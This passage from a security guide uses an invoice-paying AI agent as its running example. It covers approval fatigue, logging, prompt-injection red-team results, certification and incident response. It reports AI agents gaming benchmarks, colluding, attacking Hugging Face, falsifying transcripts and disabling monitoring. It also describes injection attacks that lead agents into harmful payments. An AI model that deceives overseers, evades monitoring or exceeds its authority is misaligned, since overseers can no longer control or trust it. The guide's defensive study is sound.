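Several suppliers working together could each stay below their own limit, so the company also needs a limit on the total. If the 920 smaller payments average €400, they come to €368,000 a month, or about €17,500 per working day. A limit of €25,000 on unapproved payments in any 24 hours would leave room for ordinary variation and reduce the largest possible daily loss by seven-eighths. Some genuine payments would wait for a clerk's approval on busy days, such as the end of the month. A thief could still take small amounts for weeks,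 and only later checks against orders and deliveries would reveal the theft.

### Approval fatigue

Asking less often may also lead to better decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests to run commands or change files. The figure was 97% in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Also, 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

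Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests they examine larger decisions more closely, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

In an experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

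An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic used these results to justify making the checker the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were in a test environment, where mistakes would have no consequences for them, and a clerk guarding an employer's money may be more careful. The fall in refusals during a session is harder to attribute to these factors, and it supports giving clerks fewer requests.

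The results don't justify replacing people everywhere. In an earlier Anthropic test, the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had exceeded its user's wishes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The invoice company could use an automated checker for its 920 smaller payments and keep clerks for the 100 riskier requests. It could also occasionally add harmless false requests to the queue to measure how many its clerks catch.

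### Agents that mislead their approvers

Even attentive reviewers can approve the wrong thing if the agent gives them false information. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it. Technical experts were more easily deceived in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to the content. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the work and make checking easy.

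OWASP lists this problem as ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation, in which confident, polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name no incident for it, but OWASP describes a scenario similar to the invoice agent, in which a malicious email makes an assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The user trusts the assistant's answer and makes the transfer personally.

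OWASP also warns that attackers may overwhelm reviewers with requests and false deadlines. It recommends limiting the number of requests, automating low-risk approvals and sharing the rest among reviewers. It also suggests giving reviewers AI-written summaries, but this is riskier because an email that tricked the agent could also influence the summary.

Anthropic designed its checker to avoid this problem. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A clerk's approval screen can follow the same principle. Ordinary software should fill it with the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers, the amount, the order and the delivery record from the company's own systems. For a change of bank details, the clerk should phone the supplier on a number already on file. The approval should apply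 only to the exact account and amount on the screen, so nobody can substitute another payment afterwards.

### What a log must hold

After a wrong payment, investigators need to find out who or what caused it. The table shows the log entries they would need for the original €4,800 fraud, when the payment tool still accepted any account.

| Item | Entry | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | None; an email started the task | To know whether anyone requested or approved the payment |
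| Agent | Its name, running copy and version | To find other payments by the same copy |
| Authority | The token's identifier and the rule that allowed the payment | To see which permission was too broad |
| Input source | The email, with its sender, and any notes from memory | To find the hidden text |
| Tool | "Release payment", with the invoice number, amount and account | To see exactly what the model requested |
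| Result | The bank's reference and the time | To confirm that the money left |

Every entry for the invoice should carry the same task number, so investigators can put the entries in order. If a clerk approved the payment, the log should hold a copy of what the clerk saw on the screen. The log should never contain the token itself.

ASD's ACSC recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs. In the invoice system, the scaffolding, the policy engine and the payment tool would each send entries to a separate server, using credentials that can add entries but can't change or delete them. OWASP recommends cryptographically signed logs that nobody can alter. One common method includes a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. The company should also store the latest hash elsewhere, because an attacker who controlled the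 log server could otherwise recalculate the whole chain.

These measures protect entries after the software writes them, but don't ensure that the entries are accurate. The Five Eyes agencies therefore suggest using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. The invoice company can compare the payment tool's entries with its bank statement every day.

The agencies also want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning, which may reveal why it chose an action. That reasoning is weaker evidence than a record of the tool call. When asked, the Replit agent said it had panicked, but a model can give a plausible explanation that is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examines how well current oversight methods, including monitoring and incident investigation, would work as AI systems become more capable.

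### More records than anyone can read

Complete logs are too long to read. At 5,000 words per prompt, 12,000 calls a month produce 60 million words, which would take 4,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Much of this is repetition, because the scaffolding resends the same email and contract to the model at each step. Storing each document once and referring to it by its hash saves space without losing evidence.

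ASD's ACSC recommends combining automated log analysis with human review. Software could flag every payment without a matching order, every attempt to repeat a refused action and every change to the agent's permissions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the UK's NCSC also wants organisations to include agents' activity in their security monitoring, so these alerts should go to the security team as well as the accounts department.

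A random sample can find problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it is unlikely to find rare ones. If one of the month's 1,000 invoices is fraudulent and a clerk reviews 50 of them, the chance that the sample includes it is 5%. If 20 are fraudulent, the chance of including at least one rises to a little under two-thirds, and the clerk still has to recognise it as fraudulent.

### Responsibility for an approval

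If a clerk approves a false change of bank details and the company loses €4,800, the log records the clerk as the approver, even though the clerk may have had no way to know the change was false. ASD's ACSC tells organisations to clearly assign responsibility for an agent's errors, but it does not say how to divide that responsibility between the person who approves an action and the people who designed the approval process.

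A fair division would hold each person responsible for what they could control. The clerk is responsible for phoning the supplier, if that is the rule and there was time, and the manager who runs the agent is responsible for making sure the check can work. If the screen showed only "supplier record updated, all checks passed" and 60 more requests were waiting, the clerk's approval gave the company almost no protection, and the manager should be held responsible for the loss.

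This division could encourage clerks to approve requests they don't understand and blame the screen. The company can prevent that by requiring them to refuse any request they can't explain, and by never penalising them for the delay. If clerks keep refusing one kind of request, such as a database command, the company should send those requests to someone who can read them or stop the agent from making them.

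The log can help show whether the approver checked a request before approving it. Forty approvals in two minutes leave three seconds for each, which is too little time to compare two account numbers, let alone phone anyone. A longer time is weaker evidence that the approver did check, since they may have left the screen open during lunch.

Assigning responsibility inside the company doesn't settle who is legally liable. A vendor whose agent misled the clerk may argue that its customer approved the payment. The invoice company's contract with the vendor should therefore specify what the approval screen must display and who bears the loss if that information is wrong.

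## Testing an agent's security and certifying it

Before the invoice company relies on its payment limits, approval screens and logs, testers should attack the agent and record what happens. The results show which controls work, but they depend heavily on who attacks, how often and with what methods.

### What an agent test contains

A tester can examine a language model by sending it prompts and judging the answers. The model behind the invoice agent passes such a test if it refuses to help forge an invoice, but this doesn't show whether the agent would pay a forged invoice that arrived by email.

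To test an agent's security, the tester needs a realistic copy of its surroundings, including a mailbox, a contract database and a payment tool that moves no real money. Many tests use AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a messaging system and a bank. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, explains how these tests work. The agent receives an ordinary task, and the tester plants a malicious task in data the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

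Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes the framework as measuring both an agent's usefulness and its resistance to attack. Both matter because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. Reflection, a company that develops AI models anyone can download, compared 11 models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). One of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra, carried out only 1.2% of the tasks planted as attacks in one test and 4.6% in another. But it completed only 61% and 22% of the ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it.

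The score should also reflect how much harm each attack does. CAISI tried five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most harmful was stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but a company would care far more about the ransom than the email. For the invoice agent, a false payment should count for more than a disclosed invoice number.

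### The US hijacking study of January 2025

CAISI's study tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the simulated office tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time on other office tasks that the testers had set aside. They also worked in the other three environments, although the testers had not designed them for those.

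The model was the same in both tests, so the 11% was low mainly because the old attacks were weak. CAISI also repeated its attacks for the five malicious tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is long out of date, but these testing problems remain.

### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. All the models were successfully attacked at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

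In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if software confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a separate judge found that its final message hid the attack from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. The invoice agent runs unattended, so a false payment is a loss even if the agent reports it. The company should therefore ask for the rate of all harmful actions, not only hidden ones.

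Attacks that had beaten the strongest model worked best on other models. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern. A tester with a small budget should start with attacks that have beaten strong models.

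Unlike most criminals, the participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. But they had only one turn to succeed, so the competition didn't test attacks that build up over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against using them to judge how secure a model is in real use.

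### Results for 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) includes results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. A single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

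These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports tests in which Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, was trained and tested on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each test scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with an earlier version of Shade, with a stronger version, and with the stronger version against a filter that looks for injections in tool results.

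| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much worse against the stronger one, so the ranking of models can depend on the attacker. Anthropic considers the test with the stronger attacker far easier for the attacker than real conditions, because criminals can rarely practise on the exact system they plan to attack.

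All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that a safety classifier had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A company that tests only the model named in its contract could therefore miss the weaker model that sometimes replaces it.

Reflection's tests used one fixed message, written as if it came from the user, that asked the agent to complete the attacker's task first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted it in all 949 attempts in one test and all 560 in the other, while Inkling 1T failed 43% and 45% of the time. A short instruction to ignore commands in tool results cut Inkling's failure rates to 1.1% and 4.6%. An attacker could get around that instruction by rewording the message, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the tests don't measure resistance to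 attackers who adapt.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) is closer to the invoice agent's work because it tested models on business compliance documents containing hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the instructions 10.7% of the time on average, and three older open models followed them more than 83% of the time. Four types of attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 at most 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have succeeded much more often. The test did not measure whether the models correctly handled documents without hidden instructions.

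Results like these go out of date even if the agent stays the same, because attackers get better models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) finds that more capable models are generally better at writing injections.

### What repeated attempts do to a pass mark

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100).

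| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A pass mark of "blocks 99% of attacks" is too lenient for the invoice agent, because a criminal can send it 100 emails for almost nothing. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 5%, the company would need to hold the attackers' success rate to about 0.05% per attempt. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 attempts without a single success, since the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of error-free trials.

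Repeated attack attempts are not independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan benchmark, in which very strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The 4.7% rate is also about nine times the 0.5% measured for the same model in the competition, so a success rate means little without a description of the attacks.

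The gap exists mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios, but every attempt failed in nine of them. The setting also matters. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, but when it operated a graphical interface in another test, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200.

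Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure, find wording that works nearly every time, and use it against every company with the same agent. The invoice company should therefore ask for both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

The average number of successes is easier to calculate because the attempts don't have to be independent. If the average success rate stays at 1%, 100 attempts produce one success on average, however unevenly the successes are spread. The agent can pay up to €2,500 without a clerk's approval, so if each success causes one false payment, the average loss from 100 attempts would be at most €2,500. Checks in the payment tool should make it much lower.

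Those checks assume that some injections will fool the model, so the company needs separate pass marks for the model and the whole system. It could pass a model that sometimes requests a false payment, but the whole system should fail the test if it makes even one payment to an unverified account.

### What an assessor can ask for

A company can have its agent certified against AIUC-1, a standard from a private company rather than a formal body such as ISO. An assessor can combine the certificate with other kinds of evidence. These kinds of evidence differ in what they examine and how long their results last.

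| Option | What it examines | Who usually pays | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise | How a working agent behaves under attack | The agent's owner or vendor | Until the model, tools, instructions or attacks change |
| OWASP's AIVSS score | How severe one flaw is in one system | Whoever scores it; the method is free | Until the flaw or the system changes |
| OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment | How well an organisation manages AI | The organisation; the method is free | Until its practices change |
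| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls, code, settings and logs, plus attacks on the agent | The company seeking the certificate | 12 months, if the agent keeps passing regular tests |

The Cloud Security Alliance's 2025 guide helps testers plan a red-team exercise but doesn't set a pass mark. ASD's ACSC advises developers to evaluate an agent with different tools, models and levels of autonomy, and with and without other agents present. The invoice company should therefore ask which combinations the testers tried. Vendors often commission red-team exercises, as Reflection did when it hired Gray Swan to test Beam. An outside tester is more independent than the vendor's staff, but the vendor may still influence the scope of the test.

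AIVSS, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, starts from the standard severity score for software flaws and adjusts it for features such as autonomy and access to tools. The same flaw would score higher in an agent that pays suppliers than in a chatbot. The score helps a company decide what to fix first, but it covers only known flaws. The maturity assessment covers the organisation's practices, such as governance and testing, so a company could score well on it and still give one of its agents an excessive payment limit.

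AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents from AIUC, a company that also works on insurance for them. It has 51 requirements, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a sales page for a service that helps companies meet them. Sensiba, an audit firm, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, followed by tests with thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers a similar combination of audit and adversarial testing. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry. All of these organisations sell or promote the certificate, so their descriptions are not evidence that certified agents suffer fewer attacks.

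Fin, which sells customer service agents, estimates in *AIUC-1 Certification* that certification takes four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months. If a vendor changes its model the day after a test, customers could use the untested version for almost three months under a valid certificate. The invoice company's contract should require notice and a new test before any model change. Cisco recommends blocking a deployment if test results get worse for the most important types of attack.

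The assessor should also read the scope of the certificate. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", and the vendor chooses which agent to certify and who audits it. A certificate for an agent that only reads invoices gives no assurance about a version that can pay them.

### Whether to certify when validation is unreliable

ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that existing tests can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. They conclude that these weaknesses make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security. The results for Opus 5 support this conclusion, since a buyer who saw only the earlier 2.7% would have had no reason to expect 90.9%.

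There is still a good case for certification. Reflection's simple attack succeeded 45% of the time against one model and never against another, so a buyer can't tell how vulnerable an agent is without testing. An auditor can also examine code and logs that a vendor would not show every customer. Having to pass another test in three months gives the vendor a reason to fix problems it might otherwise postpone.

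A certificate does harm if a company drops other controls because of it. The invoice company can reasonably use one to reject poor products, but it should keep the same payment limits for a certified agent as for an uncertified one. The agencies' warning applies less to the payment tool than to the model, because the tool is ordinary software with a few fixed rules, each of which testers can check directly.

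### Evidence for the invoice agent

An assessor should first ask for a list of what the testers examined: the model version and any models that replace it, the standing instructions, the eight tools and their limits, and the contents of the agent's memory. Without this list, the assessor can't tell whether the results apply to the agent that is paying suppliers.

The next evidence should come from tests that bypass the model. A tester uses the agent's credentials to send requests directly to the payment tool, which should refuse each of these: a payment to a supplier with an unverified account, an amount above the purchase order, an eleventh payment within an hour, a second payment of the same invoice, and a payment while the policy engine is switched off. The company can repeat these tests after each update.

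Outside testers who know the design should then attack the complete agent through emails, attachments, contracts and messages from suppliers' agents. They would make 200 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, or 4,000 in total. For each scenario, they should report how often the model requested a harmful action, how often the harm occurred, and how many genuine invoices the agent still handled correctly. Afterwards, they should send genuine invoices in new sessions to check whether an attack left anything harmful in memory.

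The assessor should compare the test results with logs from normal work, because agents may behave differently during evaluation. The company can help by occasionally sending the live mailbox an unannounced test invoice that lists a bank account the company controls.

If a test report lists no successful injections in 4,000 attempts, the assessor should ask how skilled the attackers were and whether they adapted their methods. A report is better evidence that the company's money is safe if it describes several injections that worked on the model and shows that the payment tool blocked each resulting request. The report should also list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model, a new tool or a higher payment limit.

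## Responding when an agent goes beyond its instructions

Tests can't show everything an agent will do, so the invoice company also needs a plan for when the agent does something nobody asked for. Most companies already have a plan for security incidents, but they usually wrote it to deal with intruders.

### Why ordinary incident response fits badly

NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, follows the six functions of the agency's Cybersecurity Framework. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NIST Releases Updated Incident Response Guidance Under Its Cybersecurity Framework* (2025), the later functions are to look for attacks and compromises, contain and eradicate the incident, inform the people concerned, and restore what the incident damaged. After an ordinary break-in, eradication means deleting the intruder's software, locking the stolen account and fixing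 the flaw that let the intruder in.

Suppose the invoice agent starts paying suppliers before their goods arrive, because this empties its queue faster. The company has no intruder to remove, and software that looks for intruders raises no alarm because the agent is using valid credentials on its usual machine to call a tool it needs for its work. The agent may also keep making payments, up to ten an hour, while staff read the logs.

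The usual definition of an incident, which NIST, NSA and CISA quote, also causes problems. It requires that an event either endanger information or systems "without lawful authority" or violate a law or security policy. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The policy clause covers some of these cases. If the invoice company has a written rule to pay only after delivery, the early payments violate it and count as an incident. Without a written rule, staff may think they have nothing to report.

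The cause can also be hard to find. Microsoft warns that an AI system's behaviour may result from a combination of its training, the documents it retrieved and the user's request, so investigators may never isolate a single defect. Ordinary security monitoring also misses signs such as a change in behaviour after an update. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) says an organisation that can't tell how far the damage extends may shut down far more than it needs to.

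### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

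Some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and many agents assigned those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly assumed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. Agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

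The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once, so the end of the attack isn't evidence that a safeguard worked. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI also described a later compromise of its own infrastructure, which METR did not investigate.

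*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites that summer. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. This is a guess, but it suggests that the companies have little trust in their own monitoring.

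METR's work also shows how hard the evidence can be to review and trust. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. These changes were small, but they mean investigators can't rely on an agent's transcript alone.

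The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further and establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests shorter initial investigations to provide basic facts sooner. The invoice company could answer questions about its own safeguards, but only the model's developer can examine the training.

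### The October 2026 practices

Three months after the attack, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices for control incidents, in which agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The agencies say an AI system causes a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident happens to a system or its data. One event can be both. By these definitions, the July attack was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face.

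The definition is hard to apply in the first hour of an incident. If the invoice agent pays the wrong account, the company doesn't yet know whether hidden text in an email caused the payment, which would put it outside the definition. NSA (2026), in its announcement of the practices, describes control incidents more loosely as significant actions outside the user's intent, which would include the payment either way. The company should respond the same way in both cases and decide later whether to call the payment a control incident.

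The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one. For example, the invoice agent might ask to pay an unverified account without any malicious prompting, and the payment tool might block the request. The company would lose no money, but it would learn that only the tool had prevented a loss.

The table lists the practices by stage.

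| Stage | Practices | Possible use for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Payment limits and a rehearsed stop |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Alerts that the agent can't switch off |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | A copy of the prompt and memory, then a full stop |
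| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before a restart | A new check in the payment tool |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Calls to the bank and suppliers, and any report the law requires |

Under the first practice, an organisation should decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios and build software that responds automatically. It should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in its security settings. Under the second, it should run drills, use outside auditors and have a way to score incidents by severity. The agencies leave more work on severity scores for later, so two companies could rate the same incident differently.

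Practice 4 addresses a problem that has already occurred. Boone reports that, according to California's attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The guidance also asks that executives hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

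Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices focus especially on models that developers haven't yet released or that run with reduced safeguards, but the NSA's announcement strongly encourages every organisation using such agents to adopt them. Some of the advice doesn't apply to companies that use a provider's model over the internet. For example, the agencies tell developers to watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which these companies don't have.

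### Advice for organisations that deploy agents

The Five Eyes guidance was written for companies like the invoice company. It advises them, as quoted by TinyFish, to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". TinyFish takes this to mean that companies should design for recovery because nobody can certify that an agent will behave correctly. The UK's NCSC also wants every deployment to have an incident plan, and considers an agent not ready if the organisation can't contain it.

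The Five Eyes advice applies whether or not an attacker caused the harm, which makes it easier to follow during an incident, but it gives less detail than the October document on what to do once something has gone wrong. The October document sets out the stages of a response, from preparation to public reporting. A deployer can use those stages as a checklist and the Five Eyes priorities to decide what matters most.

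A developer that stops a test loses time and computing power, while a deployer that stops a working agent may leave customers or suppliers waiting. The deployer also depends on the developer for facts about the model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work, along with an update to SP 800-61. Until NIST does that work, the invoice company's contract with the model provider should include a 24-hour emergency contact and a duty to preserve records.

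### An emergency stop in working order

IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* advises companies to plan, before deploying an agent, how they will stop it, revoke its authority, preserve its records and reverse its actions. Saul (2026), who leads the incident response team for AWS's customers, suggests listing every account, key and delegation token the system uses, and preparing a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking essential services.

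The company first has the operating system freeze the agent's scaffolding, which an administrator can do directly or a clerk can do by pressing a switch. Sending the model a message to stop is not enough, because the model may not follow it. The company must also stop other running copies, any helpers the agent has created, and the scheduler, which might otherwise restart the agent a minute later. Freezing the machine is better than switching it off, because the current prompt may exist only in working memory and would be lost.

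The company should next cut the agent's network access and its link to the model. Without the model, the scaffolding can't choose another step. The company should make these cuts at a firewall or gateway outside the agent's machine, so that nothing on the machine can undo them. Cancelling the agent's key for the model provider also stops any forgotten copies that use the same key. Programs that the agent has already started on other systems may not need a model, so staff have to look for them separately.

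The company then revokes the agent's credentials everywhere, including refresh tokens and grants at outside services. Some tokens keep working after revocation until they expire, so each important tool should also have its own list of blocked agents. Halting the agent first helps, because a running agent that loses one credential may look for another. If staff can't find every copy of the agent, they should revoke the credentials immediately, without waiting for the other steps.

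Before cleaning anything, staff copy the frozen machine, the agent's memory and the logs, and ask the model provider to keep its records. The October practices recommend single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that an organisation discards after one task. Discarding machines limits what an agent can leave behind but can also destroy evidence, so stopping the agent should also switch off automatic deletion.

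The company should undo the agent's changes only then, because a restored database may no longer show what the agent did to it. Bank transfers are an exception, since an hour's delay can make the money unrecoverable. Notification comes last, but within minutes the company should tell anyone who can still limit the damage, such as a bank or another company whose systems the agent has entered.

### Stopping the invoice agent after payments have left

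On a Tuesday, the invoice agent starts paying for goods that haven't arrived. Its standing instructions prohibit this, but the payment tool doesn't check deliveries. Between 10:00 and 10:42, the agent sends eight payments of €2,250 each, or €18,000 in total. Other payments in the past 24 hours came to €7,000, so the ninth request would exceed the €25,000 limit on unapproved payments. The tool holds it for a clerk, who sees that the warehouse has no delivery record.

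| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:50 | The clerk presses the stop switch, which freezes the agent and blocks it at the payment tool | No more payments can leave |
| 10:52 | The IT team cuts the network and cancels the key for the model | Any other copy with the same key stops too |
| 10:55 | The clerk phones the bank | The bank cancels three payments it hasn't yet sent, worth €6,750 |
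| 11:00 | The IT team revokes the certificate, tokens and mailbox grant | Nobody can reuse the agent's access |
| 11:30 | The IT team copies the frozen machine, memory and logs | Investigators can see what the agent read before it paid |
| 12:00 | The clerk calls the five suppliers that received money | They return €11,250 or treat it as an advance |

The recovery goes well because the money went to real suppliers that want to keep a customer. If the accounts belonged to a criminal, the company's bank could ask the receiving bank to freeze or return the money, but it might already be gone. An emergency stop can't reverse a completed transfer, so limits on the payment tool protect the money better than a fast response does.

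The company also has to correct any emails that told suppliers a payment was on its way, and staff should check the agent's notes for false statements that goods have arrived. They should search past payments for the same fault, because the agent may have paid others too early without reaching the limit.

Before restarting the agent, the company adds a delivery check to the payment tool and tests it. The manager responsible for the agent approves the restart, and clerks approve every payment for the first week. If the company only strengthened the standing instructions, the agent could do the same thing again.

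Clerks can process the usual 48 invoices a day by hand in about an hour and a half, so stopping the agent over a false alarm would disrupt this company very little. The company should let any clerk stop the agent on suspicion. A hospital that uses an agent to route urgent test results would need a partial stop or a manual process ready to replace the agent, because stopping it could also harm patients. Saul's decision tree should record this kind of difference.

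Drills show whether the stop works in practice. If the clerk needs half an hour to find someone with the right password, an agent making ten payments an hour of up to €2,500 each could pay out another €12,500, unless it reaches the daily limit first.

### Organisations harmed by someone else's agent

The October practices are for the organisations that run agents, although others may suffer the damage. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the document for leaving victims "dangerously exposed".

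Practice 8 of the document covers coordinating with affected parties and comes before the practices on notifying the government and the public. The agencies also ask organisations to create channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and send information. These channels matter because a victim may notice the damage before the agent's owner does.

The criticism is still reasonable, because the document isn't written for victims and its practices are voluntary. A company in Hugging Face's position can't use them to force an agent's owner to hand over logs or pay for repairs. It may not know whose agent attacked it, and then a reporting channel doesn't help. OpenAI's public announcement came ten days after the attack began, but a victim needs some facts much sooner, such as which systems the agents entered, which credentials they used and where any copied data went.

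If the invoice company's agent sends one supplier's prices to another, the company should tell the affected supplier what was sent, when, and to whom. If a supplier's agent harms the company, the company will want the same information, so its contracts should require both sides to provide it. The company should also plan to block an unknown agent without the owner's help, using the same methods it would use against any other intruder.

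### What is voluntary and what the law requires

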